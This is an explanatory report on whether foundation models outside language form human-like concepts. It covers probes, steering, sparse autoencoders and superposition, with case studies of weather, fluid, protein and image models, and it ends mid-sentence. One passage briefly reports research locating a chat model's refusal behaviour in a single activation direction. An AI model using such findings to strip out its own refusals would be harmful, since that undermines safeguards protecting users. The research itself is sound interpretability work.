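# Whether concept formation is a general property of foundation models beyond language

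## The question and the tools used to answer it

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data so that it can be reused for many purposes. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the most familiar, but similar methods now produce models of images, sound, proteins, DNA, weather and physical simulations. These models usually learn by predicting something, such as the next word in a text or the next state of the atmosphere. Language models trained this way develop internal features that match human concepts, such as a famous landmark or the sentiment of a film review, without anyone programming them in. The open question is whether large trained models in general form concepts, or whether language models inherit theirs from the people who wrote the text. Most of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal computations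 as well as its outputs.

### Why text is a special case

People sort the world into categories before they write about it. Their sentences contain words like "storm" and "enzyme", and mention capitals next to countries. A model trained to predict such sentences can easily learn the categories too, so finding them inside it is not very surprising.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) contrasted this with the data used to train physics models. A fluid simulation is a series of grids of pressures and velocities, with no entry labelled "vortex". A model can represent a vortex only by learning something about the rules that generate the numbers. The researchers argued that there is therefore less reason to expect the model's internal features to correspond to human concepts. Protein models likewise receive a chain of amino acids, with nothing marking the stretch that will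 sit in a cell membrane.

The contrast is real but imperfect, because people chose which variables to record on the weather grid and which proteins to sequence, and many image models learn from captions. It is also harder in physics to say what a match would look like. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) point out in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* that language describes its own concepts, whereas fluid dynamicists still dispute what counts as a coherent structure in a flow.

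### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear rule (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result on. The numbers at an inner layer for a given input are called the layer's activations. GraphCast, the Google DeepMind weather model that MacMillan and Ouellette studied, has one list of activations for each of 40,962 points on the globe at each of 16 layers. They ran it on 40 years of six-hourly weather records and collected 2.39 billion lists per layer.

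A list of $d$ numbers is also an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. A direction $\phi$ is an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product $\phi \cdot h$ is how far an activation $h$ extends along $\phi$, and it equals the sum of the products of their matching entries.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many scientific ones, each layer adds its result to a running total:

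$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{update}_{\ell}$$

An activation is then the sum of everything earlier layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive structure as central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions.

The linear representation hypothesis goes a step further and holds that features are directions. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

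$$h \approx a_1\phi_1 + a_2\phi_2 + a_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength on the current input. An early hint came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". The pattern was patchier than its fame suggests. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one widely used set of embeddings got 75% on some analogy tests and under 30% on a larger one.

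There is still a decent theoretical reason to expect features to be directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. This is a reason to expect many such features, but the strong version of the hypothesis, that *every* feature is a direction, has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several other language models represent numbers on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well.

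The weak version, on which some features are directions, has the opposite fault, because almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. So a sentiment direction in a language model is rather little evidence about whether a weather model has a cyclone direction, which has to be checked in the weather model itself.

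### More features than neurons

If each neuron represented one feature, finding a network's features would be easy. Some neurons do represent one feature, especially in image networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed that this happens because of superposition, where a network stores more features than a layer has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can still grow exponentially when the network must also read them back linearly.

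Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it seems slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues tested when the benefit of storing extra features outweighs this interference by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

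Recovering the features takes a non-linear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the smallest case, where two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

This reasoning requires only that features be usually absent, so it is not limited to language. Physical data have many such features. In the labels that MacMillan and Ouellette used, for example, points outside a tropical cyclone outnumber points inside one by about 10,000 to 1. It is less settled whether superposition actually occurs in large models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, since neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

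### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether activations carry a property someone has named in advance. The researcher first collects activations for inputs with known labels, say, points inside and outside a cyclone. The next step is to fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ in

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ reads as the probability that the property is present. The test is how well the probe does on inputs that played no part in the fitting. Since $w$ is itself an arrow in activation space, a probe that works also supplies a candidate direction.

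Overall accuracy can mislead when a property is rare. A probe that always predicted "no cyclone" would be right 9,999 times in 10,000. MacMillan and Ouellette, who probed one feature at a time, therefore averaged the error separately over cyclone points and over all other points, and weighted the two averages equally.

A probe may fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose discs they were rather than by their color. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the network may not use it.

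### Steering by difference of means

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation along it and watch the output. The commonest recipe for getting the direction needs two groups of inputs, one with the property and one without. Average the activations over each group, calling the averages $\mu$ and $\nu$, and subtract:

$$\Delta = \mu - \nu$$

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels, and what remains is the difference between them. Then run the model on a fresh input, and at the chosen layer replace the activation $h$ with

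$$h' = h + \alpha\Delta$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the property and a negative one away from it. Practical versions add normalization steps. When Fear and colleagues applied the method to a fluid-simulation model, they scaled the push to the size of the activation and then restored the activation's original length.

The weak point is the choice of groups. If every stormy example comes from September and every calm one from March, $\Delta$ will include the difference in season as well as the storm, and this won't be apparent from the calculation.

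### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and mean differences both need a person to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled activations and learns a large dictionary of directions, with the aim of rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. The version that MacMillan and Ouellette used has these parts:

1. The encoder subtracts a constant offset $b$ from the activation and scores the result against every dictionary entry: $s = W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)$. There are normally far more entries than neurons.
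2. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all others to zero: $a = \text{TopK}(s)$.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the survivors: $\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature direction of length one, so $a_i$ measures the strength of feature $i$.

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small. One SAE for GraphCast had 4,096 dictionary entries with $k = 32$. Earlier SAEs had no top-k rule. Instead, their training objective included a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |a_i|$, on the total strength of the active features. Barez and colleagues note that this penalty also reduces the strength of features that are plainly present.

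Because an SAE can use only a few dictionary entries for each input, it does best when its entries correspond to things that recur in the activations. Researchers then interpret each entry, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An SAE will produce a dictionary for any collection of vectors, which is one reason to doubt that its features always reflect what the model learned.

A small case shows the mechanism at work. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose directions point 120 degrees apart, one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues saw their toy networks adopt:

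$$\phi_A = (1,\ 0) \qquad \phi_B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \phi_C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Neither neuron represents a single feature. The first rises with A and falls with B or C, and the second rises with B and falls with C. But if the features nearly always occur one at a time, the activations lie along three rays, and an SAE with three entries and $k = 1$ can nearly eliminate its error by placing an entry along each ray. Suppose it has done so, with $b = 0$.

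Suppose an input contains B at strength 2, so the activation is $(-1,\ 1.73)$. The encoder scores A at −1, B at 2 and C at −1. The two −1s are the interference. The top-k rule discards them and keeps $(0, 2, 0)$, and the decoder multiplies $\phi_B$ by 2 to recover the original activation, so the autoencoder can distinguish three features using only two neurons.

The SAE makes errors when features occur together. With A at strength 2 and B at strength 1, the activation is $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ and the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the SAE underestimates A and misses B. If all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to $(0, 0)$, the same activation as when none are present.

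### Scoring a match with F1

Once an SAE has produced thousands of features, researchers need a number for how well one of them matches a label. The usual choice is the F1 score. Imagine 1,000 points on a weather grid, 8 of them inside a cyclone. A feature is active at 10 points, and 6 of those really are inside the cyclone. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 6/10 = 0.6. Its recall, the share of cyclone points it catches, is 6/8 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

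$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Accuracy would barely distinguish this feature, which is right at 99.4% of points, from one that never activates, which is right at 99.2% but has an F1 of 0. On GraphCast, the best single SAE feature for tropical cyclones had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

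Features have graded strengths and labels are usually yes or no, so comparing them also requires a cutoff. In *PairSAE*, a paper on a model of protein structure, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and tried cutoffs in steps of 0.1. They picked the best feature for each label on one set of proteins and reported its score on another. The second set matters because, among 16,384 features, a few will fit almost any label by luck. They then counted the labels for which a feature reached an F1 of at least 0.5, a conventional and fairly lenient threshold.

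### The findings in language models

Researchers refined most of these tools on language models, and the results prompted them to try the tools elsewhere. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Robert Huben and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small public language model, and found interpretable features, including one for words that begin with "w". In 2024 researchers at Anthropic did the same at far larger scale with the company's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. The same year Andy Arditi and colleagues used a difference of means to show that a chat model's refusal of a request could depend on a single direction. By 2026 researchers were qualifying these results as well as extending them. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may play no causal role, and *There Is More to Refusal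 in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions around a shared core.

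## What counts as a concept inside a model, and what "general" would mean

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was convincing because it matched its concept and affected the model's output. Many features found outside language have only one of these kinds of evidence, and some have other kinds. Whether a weather or protein model "has a concept" therefore depends on how "concept" is defined.

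Researchers define "concept" in different ways. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a program that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, treats a concept as a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by the number of target squares still empty. Barez and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a concept is any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. This report uses the narrower sense at issue in the debate about language models, in which a concept is a feature that corresponds to a category or quantity people use. A feature can correspond to one in several ways, which six tests help to separate.

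### Six tests

| Test | What it requires | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Some method can read the property from the activations | A probe or an SAE feature matches the label on fresh inputs |
| Learned | Training made the property easier to read than it was in the raw input | The trained network does better than the raw input and a random-weights control |
| Used | The model's output depends on the feature in the way the concept implies | Steering changes the output as expected |
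| Abstract | The feature keeps its meaning outside the setting where researchers found it | It still works for new places, species or physical systems |
| Process-tracking | The feature follows what generates the data, rather than something that usually accompanies it | It stays correct when the cause and its usual companion come apart |
| Shared | Separately trained models form the feature too | Researchers find matching features in models with different starting weights, data or designs |

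There is a precedent for such a list in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, where Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had set for human concepts into checks on image networks. Their synthetic images combined three layouts, three shapes and two edge styles, giving 18 classes. In one check, they deleted a component such as "horizontal" from the activations and tested whether the shape and edge style remained. In another, they tested whether the deletion also stopped the system from naming the class correctly, as it should if the naming depends on that component.

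The networks did well on the checks for responding to the right visual differences, treating a component the same way across classes, and clean deletion, but badly on the check for causal dependence. Lovering and Pavlick left open whether the networks causally depend on the components, because their deletion method erased only information that a linear probe could read, and the main results came from erasing a single direction. A network can fail such a test because of the deletion method's limits, even if it does use the component.

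They also skipped Fodor's condition that people learn many of their concepts, since hardly anyone doubts that modern language-processing networks learn theirs. This condition is one of the hardest to establish for networks trained on physical measurements.

### Why reading a property does not show that the model learned it

A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations cannot contain information about a property that the input lacked. Write $x$ for the input, $h(x)$ for the activations and $y$ for the property. Then

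$$I(h(x);\,y) \le I(x;\,y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) draws a startling consequence for language. Under a mild assumption, the internal representations of a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Training adds no information. It can only rearrange what is there so that a simple reader finds it.

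Sometimes this takes very little rearranging. Vorticity is the local rate at which air rotates, and on a weather grid it is roughly

$$\omega \approx \frac{v_E - v_W}{2\Delta} - \frac{u_N - u_S}{2\Delta}$$

where $v$ is the northward wind, $u$ is the eastward wind, the subscripts mark the neighboring grid points to the east, west, north and south, and $\Delta$ is the grid spacing. This is a weighted sum of four numbers that the model receives as input. A linear probe could compute it from the raw wind map with no network in between. So if researchers find vorticity in a weather model's activations, they have shown that it is recoverable but have said almost nothing about what the model learned.

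*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to put a number on the difference. Choose a baseline $b$, such as the raw input, and compare two probes:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([b;\,h]) - \text{Perf}(b)$$

One probe uses the baseline and the activations together, and another uses the baseline alone. The gain is how much better the first probe performs, which measures what the activations add. If the baseline is the activations of an untrained copy of the model, the gain measures what training contributed.

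Whether a model has learned a concept always depends on the kind of probe used to test for it. A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the concept from the raw input, so probing the model's activations instead would give no advantage. A linear probe is a sensible choice because each layer of the network begins by applying a linear map to the previous layer's output.

### What it takes to use a concept

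Philosophers' distinctions about when an internal state stands for something help most with the test of use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a thing: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behavior. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about which ink the printer had in stock. A walker uses the information about the streets but not the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Similarly, a weather model's activations might reveal which decade a record comes from, even though the forecast doesn't depend on that information.

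Yetman adds that the system has to use the information in a way that fits its content. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map is using the map, but not what it shows about Toronto. Steering calls for the same caution, because a hard enough push along almost any direction will change a model's output. The push has to produce the change expected from that concept, and pushes of equal size along random directions should not produce it.

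Use does not require success, however. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but it is still a map. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the philosopher Harding makes the possibility of error one of three conditions for representation, alongside information and use. Some older theories leave no room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on Fred Dretske's account, smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one.

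A feature's errors can help show whether a model uses it. For example, if a cyclone feature becomes active where there is no cyclone and the model then forecasts a developing storm, that is good evidence that the forecast depends on the feature and not only on the wind data.

### Tracking a process

A feature can be useful and widely valid without representing the cause of what it predicts. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, use the textbook example of a falling barometer, which predicts a storm without causing it. The barometer works in every country, so a feature that copied it would pass the abstract test across places. But it would wrongly predict a storm if someone carried the barometer up a mountain, because pressure drops with altitude even in fine weather.

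To test for process-tracking, researchers need cases that separate a cause from the features that usually occur with it. Such cases are often rare in the training data, so a model can do well without getting them right.

### Three hard cases

MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that their best result, a GraphCast feature that matches tropical cyclones, might merely mark places where vorticity passes a threshold. GraphCast would then have no separate representation of a cyclone.

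A rotation feature would be recoverable, since hurricanes rotate strongly. It could be active for hurricanes in every ocean and so look abstract. It could also pass the usual test of whether the model uses it, because amplifying rotation should strengthen any rotating storm. When MacMillan and Ouellette amplified their feature, the forecast hurricane did strengthen, which fits a rotation feature about as well as a hurricane feature.

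The feature is active for cyclones in all the major ocean basins, which counts against the simplest version of this worry, that the feature only applies a single cutoff to vorticity. Hurricanes spin anticlockwise north of the equator and clockwise south of it, so their vorticity has opposite signs in the two hemispheres, and a single cutoff would miss those in one hemisphere. A cutoff that ignored the sign would still detect cyclones in every basin. A better test would use mid-latitude winter storms, which can rotate strongly but draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes draw theirs from the heat of a warm ocean. If the feature responded to hurricanes but not to winter storms with equal rotation, it would be tracking more than spin.

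The next case is a feature with one clear meaning that no person would name. Fear and colleagues imagine a language model feature that is perfectly consistent but rests on complicated correlations between words and matches no human idea. Such a feature could be learned, used, abstract and shared. Testing whether it tracks a process is harder, because the experimenter must first guess which one.

A feature that matches no human concept would still count as a concept for Barez and colleagues, but not in the narrower sense. The distinction affects the larger question because a model whose features were all of this kind would have formed compact, reusable variables, but not ones people already use. That might be the more exciting outcome for science. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* expresses the hope that people could interpret a protein model with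 little prior biology and learn new biology from it. But a study that starts from a list of human labels and looks for matching features cannot find unnamed ones, and counting the matches doesn't reveal how large a share of the model they make up.

GraphCast also provides the last case. Its designers built its grid from a solid with 20 triangular faces, dividing each triangle into four smaller ones six times over. Points from the early rounds keep long-range connections that later points lack. MacMillan and Ouellette found SAE features whose average activity follows the pattern of this grid. These features have a clear meaning, and they may be useful to the model, since a layer could benefit from separating well-connected points from the rest. Another forecaster on the same grid might well form them, so they could pass the shared test. But they describe the model's wiring rather than the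 atmosphere, so counting passed tests is not enough. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether such features harm the forecasts.

### What counts as a thing in a flow

The hurricane case assumes that everyone agrees on what a hurricane is. But researchers define coherent structures in a moving fluid in different ways, and MacMillan and Ouellette mention three:

- Transport. A structure is a body of fluid that travels together and mixes little with its surroundings.
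- Compressibility. A structure is whatever allows a short description of the flow, in the way that "a vortex here, moving east" can replace thousands of separate velocities.
- Predictability. A structure is a region whose behavior is easier to forecast than that of the fluid around it.

These definitions can disagree about the same storm. A mature hurricane only partly qualifies as a body of air that stays together, because it pulls in air near the sea surface and expels it at high altitude. It works much better as a compact description, because its position, size and peak wind speed summarize a great deal of weather. Ordinary usage adds the convention that a tropical storm becomes a hurricane when its sustained winds reach 119 km/h. MacMillan and Ouellette doubt that any single definition will do, and think the right one depends on the context.

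This limits what a matching score can show. The cyclone labels behind the F1 score of 0.48 came from a crowdsourced project in which people marked storms on maps, so the score measures agreement with those people. A feature could score well by reproducing the annotators' habits, or score badly while tracking something physically real, such as the most compressible part of each storm.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing quantities with an agreed equation. To find a diffusion direction, Fear and colleagues compared simulations with the same Reynolds number, which governs how turbulent a flow is, but different Schmidt numbers, which compare a fluid's viscosity with how quickly a substance spreads through it. The groups differed in their simulation settings, so nobody had to judge by eye where diffusion began.

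### The argument that concepts form whatever the data

The case for expecting concepts outside language can be laid out in steps:

1. Data from outside language have hidden structure, because relatively few causes generate a very large number of measurements.
2. Predicting such data well rewards a model for forming compact variables that it can reuse.
3. These variables appear as directions in the activations, where researchers can read them.
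4. Therefore large trained models form concepts whatever kind of data they learn from.

The claim about hidden structure is the safest. Posner and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's observation that complex systems tend to consist of parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other, which makes a short description possible. A storm, a protein fold and a gene are plausible examples of such parts. The claim does not guarantee that these parts match the categories people use.

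The argument depends mostly on the claim about prediction. A forecaster with limited capacity predicts better by representing one storm than by storing separate rules for its wind, pressure and rain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends a stronger version of this claim by adapting the "no miracles" argument, associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Physicists' theories about electrons make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Neural networks also predict new data accurately, so by the same reasoning their internal structure must at least roughly match things in the world, and the match should improve as the predictions do.

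Wrong theories have sometimes predicted accurately. Ptolemy's epicycles, for example, gave useful planetary positions for well over a thousand years. Posner and colleagues cite a modern parallel in which networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths accurately without learning Newton's mechanics.

The other objection is that many internal representations fit the same observations equally well. Suppose a model needs temperature $T$ and humidity $H$. It could store $s = T + H$ and $d = T - H$ instead and predict just as well, since $T = (s+d)/2$ and $H = (s-d)/2$. Accuracy alone therefore cannot favor $T$ and $H$ over $s$ and $d$. Some further pressure has to, such as a preference for simplicity or the rarity of certain features. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, rarity determined which features the network stored. Posner and colleagues call it an open question whether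 scale alone would supply enough pressure, and they think developers should build it into training.

The step about readable directions concerns a concept's format more than its existence. Time of day is cyclical, like the days of the week, so a weather model might well represent it as a loop. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction that steers a behavior may be only one of several structures involved. If this step fails, the tools will miss concepts that the model has.

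Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that models that predict well contain compact, reusable variables, not that these are human concepts. That conclusion also requires assuming that people formed their concepts under similar pressures. The assumption is plausible for objects such as storms, which people also need to predict, but less plausible for amino acid patterns that nobody noticed before the 20th century.

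### Three rival explanations

Researchers could find features matching human concepts for other reasons.

*People may have put the concepts into the data.* This is obvious for image models that learn from captions and less so for physics models. GraphCast's training data, the ERA5 archive, is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based simulation. Walrus, the model that Fear and colleagues steered, learned from simulations that people wrote, in which diffusion was an explicit setting. Neither model received the word "diffusion", so they would have inherited human physics without human language. If this explanation is right, the match with human concepts should weaken as the data depend less on human choices. The best tests are therefore models trained without language supervision on raw images or DNA sequences.

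*The features may come from the input statistics or the architecture.* Weather has a daily cycle, so almost any function of it will too, including the activations of an untrained network. If this explains the features, a network with random weights should show them as well. In MacMillan and Ouellette's control, the untrained GraphCast had features with daily and seasonal cycles, although the trained version's features seemed to follow actual weather more closely. The learned test is meant to check for this explanation.

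*The analyst may project the concepts onto the model.* When an analyst compares thousands of features with a list of familiar categories, some matches are bound to look good. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature labeled a "borzoi detector", after the dog breed. The label may reflect the analyst's choices as much as the network's computation, and a tidy interpretation does not show that the network relies on the feature. They also describe three teams that studied networks trained on group operations, a kind of algebra. One team explained the algorithm in 2023, another found that explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Experts disagreed even about networks whose task has an exact definition, so a feature's name in a weather model deserves caution. The best checks are steering and scoring the name on inputs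 that weren't used to choose it.

The explanations can all be partly true of the same feature. GraphCast's cyclone feature could come partly from training and partly from the physics in ERA5, and its name could also overstate what it represents. Similarly, two weather models may share a feature because they independently found something real, because they both learned from ERA5, or because one research group looked for the same labels in both.

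### How general is "general"?

"Models form concepts in general" could mean three things. In the weak version, some models trained on non-language data form concepts. In the middle version, models of most kinds of data do. In the strong version, every well-trained model does.

The three versions of the claim need very different evidence. One well-tested example establishes the weak version. For the middle version, researchers need a fair sample of data types, including failures, but they tend to study models and labels where they expect success. One clear counterexample refutes the strong version, though its defenders can reply that the model was not well trained. That reply is fair if they judge training by something other than whether the model has formed concepts, such as its accuracy on new data. If they count a model as well trained only once it has formed concepts, the strong version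 is true only by definition.

The grade also depends on the test. The strong version of "recoverable" is close to trivial, because activations that preserve the input preserve all its properties, and a powerful enough probe could extract any of them. The orbit models already make the strong version of "process-tracking" look false. The main open question is the intermediate one, whether models of most data types learn and use features that stay valid in new settings.

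"General" could also mean general across kinds of data, across architectures (network designs), or across objectives (what training rewards). Barez and colleagues say that researchers developed most current methods on transformer language models that predict the next word, although the study of circuits inside networks began with image models of a different design. They describe work on diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise, as still at an early stage. If a protein transformer trained to fill in missing amino acids forms concepts, this extends the finding to new data, but the architecture is the same and the objective is similar.

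GraphCast is more informative here because it is a graph neural network, which passes messages between connected points. But its layers add their results to a running total, much as a transformer's do, and it also learns by prediction. The Sokoban program learned by trial and error to win rewards, so its objective differs as well as its data.

Several of these systems are foundation models only in a loose sense. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, and was trained only to forecast the weather. Walrus comes closer, since its developers trained it on a varied collection of simulations, from fluid flows to supernovae, and wanted its representations to transfer to new problems. Finding a concept in a small, specialized forecaster is, if anything, evidence for generality, because its training did less to encourage reusable variables. A failure in such a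 model, as when networks predicted orbits without learning Newton's laws, is weaker evidence about what a larger model with broader data would do.

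## Models trained on images, video and sound

Some image models learn from captions and others from pictures alone, so comparing them can help test whether a model needs words to form concepts. If the concepts come from people's language, models trained without text should lack them, or at least have a poorer set.

OpenAI's CLIP learns from captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, and it trains on batches of pictures paired with their captions. Write $u_i$ for the vector of picture $i$ and $t_j$ for the vector of caption $j$. CLIP's probability that caption $j$ belongs to picture $i$ is

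$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i \cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a scale factor. Training raises the probability of the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from caption to picture. Two pictures with no colors or shapes in common can therefore end up with similar vectors because people described them in similar words. Google's SigLIP also learns from captions, but treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question.

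Meta's DINO models, including the later DINOv2 and DINOv3, learn from images without text. Training rewards the network for giving matching outputs to differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture. The studies below mostly use vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute an activation for each one.

### Neurons for a person or a character

The best-known evidence for concepts in an image model is a set of neurons in CLIP, described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021). *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) summarizes the finding as neurons that respond to the same thing in photographs, drawings and images of its name. They behave much like a cell in one person's brain that neuroscientists reported in 2005. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, that cell responded to pictures of the actor Halle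 Berry dressed as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to the letters of her name, but not to other famous actors. The usual example in CLIP is a "Spider-Man" neuron in the last layer of one version of the model, and OpenAI remarked on how closely it resembled the Halle Berry cell. The 2024 paper adds that other researchers found CLIP features for death and for music, although the pictures that activated them looked nothing alike.

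These neurons do well on the abstract test, since they keep their meaning across very different kinds of picture. But a photograph of Spider-Man, a comic panel and a picture of his name all tend to have captions containing "Spider-Man", so CLIP could have learned the connection from the captions. Only a comparison with models trained on pictures alone can show whether CLIP needed the captions.

### With captions and without

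Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP and another on DINOv2, using photographs from ImageNet, which people have sorted into 1,000 categories. They then looked at the image patches that activated each feature most.

One CLIP feature was active for Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not for Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another was active for car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 feature closest to the Brazil one responded to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. DINOv2 had no single feature for crashes, only features for particular aspects of them, such as crumpled metal in photographs.

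Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision gives CLIP knowledge that purely visual training cannot provide. "Cannot" is too strong for this evidence. They found their examples by hand, starting from CLIP features and looking for counterparts in DINOv2, and a search in the other direction might have turned up DINOv2 features that CLIP lacks. Other researchers have aligned some features across vision models. The two models also learned from different images.

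The choice of concepts to look for also matters. People connect a patterned pavement to a football shirt through the idea of a country, Brazil, and a model can learn that connection from captions containing the word. The pixels alone don't show it, so a model trained only on images has little reason to form the concept. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about whether such a model forms concepts at all.

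Sand is a fairer test, and DINOv2 has a feature for it. Stevens and colleagues added a classifier that labels every patch of a picture, then suppressed the sand feature everywhere. The classifier relabeled the sand as ground or water, and its other labels changed little. In CLIP, suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed the predicted species of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. These results are evidence that the features are used, but the outputs came from classifiers that the researchers had trained on human labels, and the results are for selected pictures, with no success rate.

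Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed the difference in training pictures. They trained a CLIP and a DINO model on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data, and gave the captions only to CLIP. They then fitted linear probes for several sets of categories:

| Categories | CLIP (with captions) | DINO (pictures only) |
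|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |

On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where guessing would score 0.1%, captions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that a model can make everyday categories readable without any text. Captions helped a lot with telling car models apart and somewhat with birds. Liu and colleagues infer that language supervision helps with fine distinctions, but DINO was slightly ahead on flowers, which doesn't fit that explanation. Perhaps captions help most when a distinction matters more to people than it affects how the picture looks. Two cars may differ only in a badge and the shape of a headlight, while many flowers differ plainly in color and form.

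Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures on which the models disagreed. Pairs that only CLIP treated as similar tended to share a type of object or some visible text, while those that only DINO treated as similar tended to share colors or style. They then connected each model to a language model and asked questions about pictures. The system with CLIP correctly answered 47.5% of questions that required reading, compared with 40.0% for the system with DINO, and the two were nearly level on other kinds of question. So the response to a written name may depend on captions more than the rest of the 2021 finding does. Liu and colleagues caution that they used only 10 million images, and mention that other researchers have since scaled both methods to models with 7 billion parameters.

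Models trained only on images can learn many features, including some that people have no names for. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINO and found that different tasks rely on different ones. Outlining objects relies on boundary features, and judging distance relies on three families of depth cues available in a single image. Classification relies on what the paper calls "Elsewhere" detectors, which perform a kind of learned negation that people probably wouldn't think to list as a visual concept.

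The same paper doubts that DINO's concepts are directions at all. It proposes that an activation is a sum of weighted averages,

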